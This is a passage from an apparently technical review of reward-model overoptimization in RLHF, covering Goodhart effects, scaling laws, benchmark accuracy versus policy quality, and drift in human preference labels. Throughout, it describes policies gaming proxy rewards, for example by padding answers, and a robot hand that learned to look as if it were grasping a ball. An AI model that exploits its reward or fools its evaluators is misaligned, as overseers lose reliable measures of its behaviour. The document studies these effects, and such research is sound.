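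Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes answers beyond anything in the proxy's training data. One example is padding, which the authors had seen from policies in other experiments. They think this effect is the main cause of β and the eventual fall in the gold score, so they read the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign that those proxies are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. The effect on the curves would look much like that of regressional Goodhart. Adversarial Goodhart would require a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. The authors thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the formulas may break down for stronger ones.

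This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the team fitted α and β to whole runs and did not vary noise and unfamiliarity separately, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

### Fresh labels in several rounds

If unfamiliar answers cause the fall, labelling the policy's new answers and training a new proxy on them ought to help. Gao and colleagues derive the size of the benefit from their PPO formula. They divide a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new proxy and a length of d/k. One round earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them together earn

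$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Fresh labels in each of k rounds add βd log k to the gold score but do not change the α term, since each new proxy has noise of its own. In the invented PPO example, the gold score at a distance of d = 7.4 is 1.48 with one round, 2.50 with two, and 3.53 with four.

The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up, so that two rounds of 3.7 take the policy to a distance of 7.4. The authors expect it to fail when the rounds become very short, but did not test it.

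Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated gold labelling and proxy training for four rounds. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters. With the first proxy, the gold score fell below zero at a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

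These results support the use of fresh labels more than they support the formula. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, so the coefficients were not constant. The best policies also restarted from the original model each round, whereas the formula lets distance accumulate. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because the policy couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization. This only partly counts against the formula, which favours short rounds, because these rounds ran long enough to do damage. The fresh labels also all came from the same gold model, so each round added new answers judged by the same standard.

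### A larger gold model and more labels

The missing formula for the number of labels arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use.

This result comes from a simplified problem where each possible answer's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution. The highest of m such draws is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels give no information about any others, so even perfect use of them can't beat the best of 2M draws. A separate argument shows that a policy with divergence K cannot gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, and the smaller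 of the two limits applies.

The argument that a policy can come close to these limits uses about √(2M) answers and a comparison of every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. For large M, the best of √(2M) draws is lower than the best of 2M by a factor of only about √2, because the logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M. The full result also includes p, the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which reduces the number of useful comparisons from M to pM.

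Developers should let the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since the divergence of best-of-n also grows as log n, twice as many comparisons would justify sampling about twice as many answers. The returns are small, however, since going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises √(log M) by less than 3%.

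The experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues with newer and larger models. The gold model is a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained ten versions of the smallest proxy, using from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each version, they ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. With M as the number of training comparisons, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

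Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The data can't separate the two formulas for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better when about a third of the labels were reversed to add noise. Without that noise, the square root fitted better for the two larger proxies. The evidence is therefore strong that returns diminish about as slowly as a logarithm, but weaker for the exact formula. The gold rewards for the four prompts examined were also skewed rather than normally distributed, so the law held up somewhat outside its assumptions.

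The published peaks are a little optimistic as a guide to practice, because the best n for each proxy was chosen using gold scores on the same prompts that are reported, and a developer has no gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) acknowledges a similar problem. Ratings from its gold evaluator were higher with larger policies and larger judges, but that evaluator was also used to select which versions of the policies to rate. With only 16 configurations, the study doesn't claim a universal law.

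### What the gold score leaves out

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as "remarkably consistent" across alignment methods and model sizes. The human judgments that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020 have the same general shape, which is the best reason to think that gold-model experiments capture something real. The agreement doesn't extend to the formulas, because the 2020 study covers one task and its few, noisy points can't distinguish one curve from another. Aouad and colleagues, whose second optimization method only reweighted stored answers, list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to do.

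The main limitation Gao and colleagues state is that their setup measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want. Labelers may choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The standard example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Labelers in OpenAI's 2019 summarization work also approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. The 2020 team responded by training its labelers closely and checking their choices against its own. A gold model trained on the 2019 labels would have given those poor summaries high scores, and a policy that produced more of them would have looked like a success.

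The authors also warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, for instance, padding raises both scores, and the experiment would make optimization look safer than it is. This could easily happen when the two models are closely related, and in the 2022 study both used the GPT-3 architecture.

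Human judges can also change their standards while an experiment is running. Stiennon and colleagues called this "labeler drift" and checked for it by having labelers compare summaries from the unoptimized model with human-written ones in most batches. A change in the labelers' preference between the two would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant, within the noise. This is reassuring about a single project with trained and supervised labelers, but it is little evidence that the public's standards stay constant over several years.

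## What benchmark accuracy predicts when the labels are taken as correct

Even if every label in a benchmark is right and stays right, the reward model with the highest accuracy might not produce the best policy. If accuracy only loosely predicted policy quality when annotators labeled the data, a disappointing policy two years later doesn't show that people's preferences have drifted.

Casper and colleagues explain that judging reward models by training a policy with each one is expensive and noisy, and that the outcome also depends on choices such as the algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computation. A bad policy may therefore result from the training rather than from the reward model. Measuring accuracy on stored labels avoids these problems, but it is useful only if it predicts how well the policies turn out.

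### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model (Llama 3 8B Instruct) on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs. The models differed only in the share of labels flipped at random before training. Each model then served as the gold reward model with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairings.

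For each pairing, the team measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and answers, using the gold model's scores to label the better answer, so the labels were correct by construction. The team then optimized a policy against the proxy, using either best-of-n with n = 1,280 or PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved. If optimizing directly against the gold model raises the gold score from 1.0 to 3.0, and optimizing against the proxy raises it from 1.0 to 2.5, the share is 75%.

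The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. More accurate proxies tended to give better policies, but proxies of similar accuracy could give quite different ones. The most accurate proxy often failed to produce the best policy. The average of 1/rank for its policy was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, where always ranking first would give 1 and always ranking second would give 0.5.

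Random flips add noise to a reward model without changing the direction of its preferences. Suppose 77% of the original labels favour the warm answer over the blunt one. If a random 15% of all labels are flipped, about 69% still favour it, so the Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.2 to 0.8 but keeps its sign. A change in taste would reverse most labels on one kind of pair, such as warm against blunt, and leave the others alone. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 therefore apply to proxies that are noisier or cleaner versions of the gold model. In half of the pairings the gold model is the noisier one, so when the two disagree, the model trained on cleaner labels is marked wrong.

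If random error were the only problem, accuracy would say everything a developer needs to know. For the regressional Goodhart case, with normally distributed scores and errors, Wen and colleagues work out numerically what share of the gain in proxy score is real. A standard identity for normal variables gives the same relation in one line:

$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

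At 65% accuracy, about 21% of the gain is real. The share is half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

The experiments didn't always follow this curve. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell, however many answers the proxy chose from. When 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped, the gold score dropped noticeably with nearly every proxy, even though some proxy-gold pairs in the two cases had similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that Goodhart effects other than random error were involved.

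The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For best-of-n, the most useful pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they combined a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further, to where most answers are good and the reward model has to tell them apart. The subject of the prompts mattered too. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on code correlated at only 0.24. With PPO, even accuracy on mathematics correlated only weakly with results on mathematics (0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

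Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These differences are too small to rely on alone. For PPO without a KL penalty, the team reports a correlation of 0.61 in its main experiment but 0.48 in an appendix, although it describes the reward models as the same. In the appendix, a moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67, but the most accurate proxy came first less often.

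### The same reward models under best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 against a different outcome. They judged policies on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills, instead of using a gold reward model. For best-of-n, the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from their own institute, which wrote 16 answers to each question. They then had 113 reward models choose among the 16. A reward model's score on the benchmark had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven such tests. (Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

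The team chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that it made little difference which answer the reward model chose. A high correlation under these conditions doesn't show that the benchmark would help a developer whose policy is already good at the task.

The deliberately weak reward models, trained on reversed labels, also raise this correlation. The team lists complete results for 17 reward models that it also used for PPO, including three of the weak ones. Calculated from these results, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.92 for all 17 models and 0.66 without the three weak ones. The benchmark is better at identifying very weak reward models than at ranking the rest.

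The team used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of the 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three built on Tulu and made weak on purpose | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
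| Two built on Tulu, with other training prompts | about 66 to 67 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | about 69 to 73 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared. Within the first group, a difference of almost 19 points in benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored about 56 on the benchmark. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models was built on Llama and gave the best result in best-of-16, but PPO training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, compared with about 6 for the first group.

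Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in lineage, meaning that the reward model and the policy started from different models. The difference was small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The same drop appeared with a second setting of the KL penalty, and accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE also failed to predict it. But the finding is based on three reward models and one policy. The team advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, rather than download the reward model itself.

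Wen and colleagues built test sets from the answers of one model at a time and found that accuracy on the policy's own answers was not consistently a better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench's mixture. The correlation was lower for best-of-n (0.64 against 0.75) and about the same for PPO (0.65 against 0.61). This can be true alongside the seemingly opposite result of Malik and colleagues, because they varied the model from which the reward model was built, whereas Wen and colleagues varied the model that wrote the test answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the policy and all ten reward models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the experiment could not reveal the effect of a mismatch between them. A developer may be able to measure accuracy on answers from other models and still need a reward model from the policy's own lineage.

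### Equal accuracy at different speeds

Best-of-n, like accuracy, depends only on which answer scores highest, whereas PPO and similar methods use the scores themselves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be almost useless for training.

Suppose a policy answers the presentation prompt warmly half the time and bluntly half the time, and almost never with gibberish. Two reward models, A and B, score the three kinds of answer as follows.

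| | Warm | Blunt | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward model B | 1.00 | 0.98 | −1.00 |

If warm is best and gibberish worst, both models rank every pair correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. They also use the same range of scores. But the policy hardly ever writes gibberish, so the only difference that affects its training is the one between warm and blunt, which is 1.00 for A and 0.02 for B. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each answer and no KL penalty, the time needed to go from 50% to 90% warm answers is inversely proportional to this difference, so training with B takes 50 times as long.

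The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the policy tends to write. It is 0.25 for A and 0.0001 for B. Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time by a factor of ten. They also prove that some reward models that get nearly every pair wrong can train a policy quickly if they score one good answer much higher than everything else. The proofs of fast training assume the simplest kind of policy and exact calculation of each update, which is impossible for a real language model.

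The team therefore ran experiments with ArmoRM as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. It trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. It made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, which kept accuracy perfect but gave a reward variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because one of only six reward models was designed to be perfectly accurate and to improve the policy slowly.

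For the first couple of passes, some proxies raised the gold score faster than the gold model did. With longer training, their advantage disappeared, and the gold score levelled off sooner or fell. High variance can't replace accuracy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most for every policy, but it didn't produce a higher gold score, because it was inaccurate.

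Variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. If a different policy wrote gibberish half the time and warm answers the other half, B would train it just as fast as A. This may explain the PPO results on RewardBench 2, where a reward model built on Llama may have given nearly equal scores to the answers that Tulu tended to write. Malik and colleagues didn't report the variances, so this is a guess.

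The same experiments also limit the finding of Wen and colleagues about who wrote the test answers. The proxy trained only on the policy's own answers was right on 66% of pairs from the policy and 63% of pairs from other models. The proxy trained only on other models' answers was right on 59% and 76% respectively, and reward models of this kind tended to be poor for training. An ordinary benchmark would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Random label flips probably make a reward model worse on all answers, in which case the source of the test answers matters little, but it can matter a great deal when reward models have seen different data.

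### Policies judged by new human votes

Gold models and skill tests don't show whether people like the resulting policy, so Frick and colleagues tested PPE against new human votes. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the copies used the same 8,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each. For each prompt, the team paired the reward model's top-ranked answer with a lower-ranked one. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the higher-ranked answers without generating new ones during training.

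The team put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and calculated a rating for each model from visitors' 12,190 votes. The best of the nine policies was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would be expected to win about 56% of votes against the worst. The untrained Llama model was rated 1178, slightly above four of the nine, though the margins of error were around ten points.

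Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. No measure from the half of the benchmark with checkable answers predicted them as well, though mathematics was the most informative subject in that half. A coarser measure, whether a reward model ranked the benchmark's 20 language models in the same order as the voters did, had almost no correlation with the ratings. Giving more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

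These numbers are uncertain. With nine points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team found the 0.80 by trying several ways of combining the categories. The nine policies also shared one starting model and one training method, DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so may be less prone to overoptimization than PPO.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because the team selected the nine partly for their high scores on it, and a test usually predicts little within a group chosen for doing well on that test. The correlation between human-preference accuracy and the ratings can't show whether the voters chose well, because the votes in the benchmark and on the finished policies came from the same website, and a shared weakness for confident or nicely formatted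 answers would have raised both. Casper and colleagues make this point about RLHF in general, where human approval is both the training signal and the test. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the correlation with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, while the correlations with the correctness measures did not change.

### Labels that average over people

All the benchmarks discussed so far treat one answer as better for everyone. A label can be right on average and wrong for a particular user, even if that user never changes their mind.

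*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that covered these points and a rejected answer that avoided them. Human annotators gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones about 1.5. The gap was smaller on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, where the preferred answers averaged 4.9 or more and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.7. The two answers therefore differ mostly, but not entirely, in how well they suit the user.

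Without any information about the user, no reward model picked the preferred answer more than 76% of the time in any of the three areas. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers. Larger models weren't reliably better. The scores were still well above chance, which Ma and colleagues attribute to an overlap between what individuals want and what most people want. A small difference in general quality between the answers may also have helped. Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt made most reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely wishes generally restored the lost accuracy and sometimes improved on it. The reward models could recognize the preferred answer with close to perfect accuracy once they had the user's actual list of wishes.

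The evidence that this benchmark predicts better policies is weak. The team applied six reward models to a small policy with half a billion parameters, and a language model judged the results against the same lists of wishes. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These figures are higher than those for two older personalized test sets (0.14 at most), but they don't justify the paper's description of the correlation as strong. With six reward models, the coefficient would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper reports narrow margins of error for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't make up for the small number of reward models.

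Differences between users can also be mistaken for drift. If a benchmark's organizers replaced its annotators with people from another country or profession, many labels might reverse even though no one's preferences had changed. A test for outdated labels has to rule this out, either by asking the same people again or by sampling the old and new annotators in the same way.

### Measuring overoptimization instead of accuracy

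Some researchers have tried to measure directly what accuracy misses about optimization, and PPE does this on a small scale. For prompts with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues plot how often the answer a reward model scores highest is correct as the number of answers it chooses from rises from 1 to 32. They record the curve's highest point, its final point and its average distance from a perfect reward model's curve. If the final point is below the highest one, the reward model has started to select wrong answers that it scores highly. Many of the reward models did this on a set of coding problems.

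These measures predicted the human ratings less well than plain accuracy did. Frick and colleagues think this may be because DPO doesn't generate new answers during training, and that the measures could be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. Their experiment can't settle this. Best-of-32 also stays within about 2.5 nats of the starting policy, much less than the distances at which PPO policies have gone wrong in gold-model experiments.

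Wolf and colleagues object to the usual practice of comparing average proxy and gold scores during training, because an average can hide the few very high scores that influence the policy most. For example, one reward model might score every answer 1.0, while another scores 95 answers in 100 at 0.5 and the other five at 10.5. Both average 1.0, but a policy optimized against the second would quickly concentrate on the five. Wolf and colleagues instead put the two sets of scores on a common scale and compare their whole distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. They repeat the comparison every 300 training steps on 2,000 instructions held out from training.

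Two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still give high scores to different answers, so comparing distributions can supplement accuracy but not replace it. The comparison also needs a gold reward model to supply the second set of scores, just as PPE's curves need a program that checks the answers.

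## What happens to a benchmark when its judges change

Benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality only loosely even when every label is right. Once some labels are outdated, accuracy also no longer measures how often a reward model agrees with today's judges. The size of the error depends on how many labels they would reverse and how often the reward model disagrees with those labels.

### The arithmetic of outdated labels

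Take a benchmark of answer pairs on which a reward model has accuracy a, and suppose that a share q of the labels is outdated. On an outdated pair, the model is wrong today if it agrees with the stored label and right if it disagrees. If its errors are independent of which labels are outdated, its accuracy by today's preferences is

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q$$

If 10% of the stored labels are outdated (q = 0.10), a reward model that scores 92% on them matches today's preferences on 83.6% of pairs. That total consists of the 82.8% of pairs where it agrees with a label that still holds and the 0.8% where it disagrees with an outdated one. A reward model that matches today's preferences on every pair disagrees with every outdated label, so it scores 90% and ranks below the first model.

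If reward models' errors are independent of which labels are outdated, their ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are outdated. A model's accuracy on today's labels is then q + a(1 − 2q), where a is its accuracy on the old labels and q is the share of labels that are outdated, and this rises with a. For example, if 10% of the labels are outdated, two models that score 92% and 88% on the old labels are right 83.6% and 80.4% of the time today, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. The perfect model is misranked because its apparent errors are not independent, since they all fall on outdated labels.

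To allow for such correlations, let c be the share of all pairs on which the label is outdated and the reward model disagrees with it. The model gains these pairs and loses the other outdated ones, a share of q − c, so its accuracy today is

$$a - q + 2c$$

For the model that scores 92%, with q still at 0.10, c can be anywhere from 0 to 0.08. Its accuracy today could therefore be anywhere from 82% to 98%, and the benchmark score alone can't narrow that range.

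| Reward model (invented, q = 10%) | Accuracy on old labels | c | Accuracy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of outdated labels | 92% | 0.8% | 83.6% |
| Agrees with every outdated label | 92% | 0% | 82% |
| Disagrees with most outdated labels | 88% | 7% | 92% |
| Matches today's preferences perfectly | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Training data probably has a large influence on c. A reward model trained on preferences from the same years as the benchmark learns the tastes of those years, which keeps c close to zero. Training on recent preferences raises c. Developers who choose reward models by benchmark score will tend to pick those with a low c, because disagreeing with an outdated label lowers the score as much as any other error.

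Some correlation is likely even without differences in training data. Pairs on which judges are almost evenly split are the easiest to reverse, and reward models probably miss them more often. That would reduce the drop in accuracy for all models without changing their order much. This effect is smaller when a prompt has four answers, as in most of RewardBench 2, because a model that rejects the outdated winner may still pick an answer that nobody prefers.

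### Votes on unchanged models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most evidence on how people's judgments of language models change. It analyses voting records from Chatbot Arena, which also supplied the human votes in PPE. Visitors there can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad.

The team kept only votes on pairs of frozen models. These are dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and open models whose published weights don't change. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. The team fitted a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, so the trend comes only from changes in verdicts on the same two models.

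For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18); the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in each of two periods, the first in or shortly before the second half of 2023 and the second from February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site it rose only from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, although the models had improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023.

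The preference between the two answers was steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that chose one answer over the other had a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its starting level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Only 8% of the votes date from 2023, and the early ones cover a small set of models, so the fall could reflect a real change in preferences or just the limited data. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore covers only 2024.

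Visitors may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do, which could make verdicts on unchanged models harsher even if people's standards stayed the same. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language, its difficulty and whether it involved code or mathematics, the trend was still 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 for easy English prompts with a single exchange, and positive in each of the seven most common languages. A subset of prompts that recurred often on the site comes closest to holding the prompts fixed. The estimate for that subset is similar, at 1.61, but its standard error is 0.96, so a trend of zero can't be ruled out.

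The website's developers also edited the code of the voting page 56 times during the period. The trend was 1.03 points a month within the stretches between edits, many of which lasted only a few days. It was 2.61 points a month within the longer stretches between the eleven largest edits. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than its size.

A vendor can also change how it runs a fixed model, for example by editing the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. The team looked for signs of such changes in the length of 40 models' answers. Only eight models passed a strict test for stable length, and the trend on pairs of those eight was 1.16. Part of the overall rise may therefore reflect changes in the answers, although this subset also differs from the full set in the models and months it covers.

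Finally, Chen and colleagues tested whether the people who voted in 2024 had always been stricter than those who voted in 2023. They followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, and found that these voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month compared with their own earlier votes. When voters judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the increase was 2.30 points a month, though this came from a much smaller sample of 11,642 votes. Newcomers' standards also rose, with the share on first votes increasing by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison didn't make a voter's next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards rise slowly.

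Identifying voters by network address weakens the comparison within voters, because an office may count as one voter and a person who votes at home and at work may count as two. Arena's visitors are also volunteers interested in comparing chatbots, so the public's standards may have risen at a different rate. The log contains no prompts or answers and no record of which other assistants a voter had used, so it isn't enough to establish whether newer models caused the rise. The data end in August 2024.

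### Why pairwise labels drift less

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between the two trends with a simple model in which each voter accepts only answers that reach a certain threshold. Suppose a voter would rate the warm answer to the presentation prompt 6 out of 10 and the blunt one 4. With a threshold of 5, they vote for the warm answer. A year later, with a threshold of 7, they reject both. They still prefer the warm answer, and on a site with only two buttons they would have voted the same way both times.

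People who judge whether a single answer is acceptable have to remember a standard, and that standard shifts as they gain experience. An "acceptable" or a "4 out of 5" from 2023 therefore means something different from the same label in 2024. People who compare two answers side by side don't need to remember a standard, but drift can still enter pairwise data if a dataset's makers build the pairs from ratings. If one answer got a 4 in 2023 and the other got a 4 in 2024, the second is probably better because its judge was stricter.

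A rising threshold can also affect labels that come from direct choices. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had people relabel part of Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset, with "both are bad" as an extra option. The original annotators had no such option, so when both answers were harmful or irrelevant, they had to pick one more or less arbitrarily. Among the pairs with low agreement in the new labelling, differing thresholds accounted for 37% of the disagreement, and clear mistakes in the original labels for only 2%. As thresholds rise, people will probably find both answers unacceptable in more of the old pairs, and their choices in those pairs will become less reliable even if no preference has reversed.

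The flat trend in the stronger model's share also does not rule out many reversals in individual comparisons. Suppose the stronger model wins 66 of 100 comparisons, and voters then come to prefer shorter answers. The stronger model loses 15 comparisons that it had won with a long answer and gains 15 that the weaker model had won with a long answer. It still wins 66, but 30 of the 100 stored labels are now outdated.

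The stronger model's share shows only the difference between losses and gains. For the months of 2024 in the data, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points, but this places almost no limit on the total number of reversals. Losses and gains would cancel exactly for any one pair of models only by coincidence, but the analysis pools many pairs, and a change in taste that helps one model's style can hurt another's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled share could hide offsetting changes. The total matters for a benchmark because an outdated label gives a wrong mark whichever model wrote the winning answer.

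### Changed minds and unreliable answers

Measuring reversals directly requires asking the same people about the same pair again. Someone who gives a different answer the second time may have changed their mind or may never have had a firm view.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking participants which of two hypothetical kidney patients should get the only available organ. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life to be gained and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

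On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6 to 20% of the time. They did so least often when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and most often when some features favoured one patient and some the other. These rates pool repetitions within one session with repetitions several days apart, so they don't measure preference drift. They give a rough idea of how often labels would reverse even if relabelling happened almost immediately.

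Elapsed time helps separate drift from noise. Carelessness should produce about as many changed answers after an hour as after a week, whereas drift should produce more as time passes. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple decision model to each person's answers in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.12.

They also tested how well a model trained on one session predicted a person's later answers. For the 153 participants who were least stable, both in their answers and in their fitted models, errors increased over later questions in three of four tests. This group's error rate was on average 16 points higher than the most stable group's. Noise alone could explain the higher error rate, but not the increase in errors over later questions.

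Updating a benchmark to match its judges' new preferences may be a mistake, even if the change grows with time. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or grown tired of reading about eight features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. The study covers days rather than years, so it can't show how quickly considered preferences change.

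Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and argue that some annotators' answers don't reflect a preference at all. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 research on public opinion, in which people asked the same political questions months apart often answered nearly at random. Their own evidence comes from two existing datasets of people's scores on a 100-point scale.

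PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, includes 683 cases where one person rated two identical or nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, or about 20%. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same, the authors classified 25 as non-attitudes, responses from people with no opinion to report, mostly because nobody could have much of a view on the content. Another 14 were preferences that the annotator had apparently constructed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These proportions depend on how the authors read the content, and they describe only the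 inconsistent cases, not preference data in general. A 15-point difference in ratings also needn't reverse a choice between two answers.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Its less consistent annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed them, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the result suggests that screening annotators more strictly in a second round of labelling could by itself reverse almost a fifth of a benchmark's harm labels.

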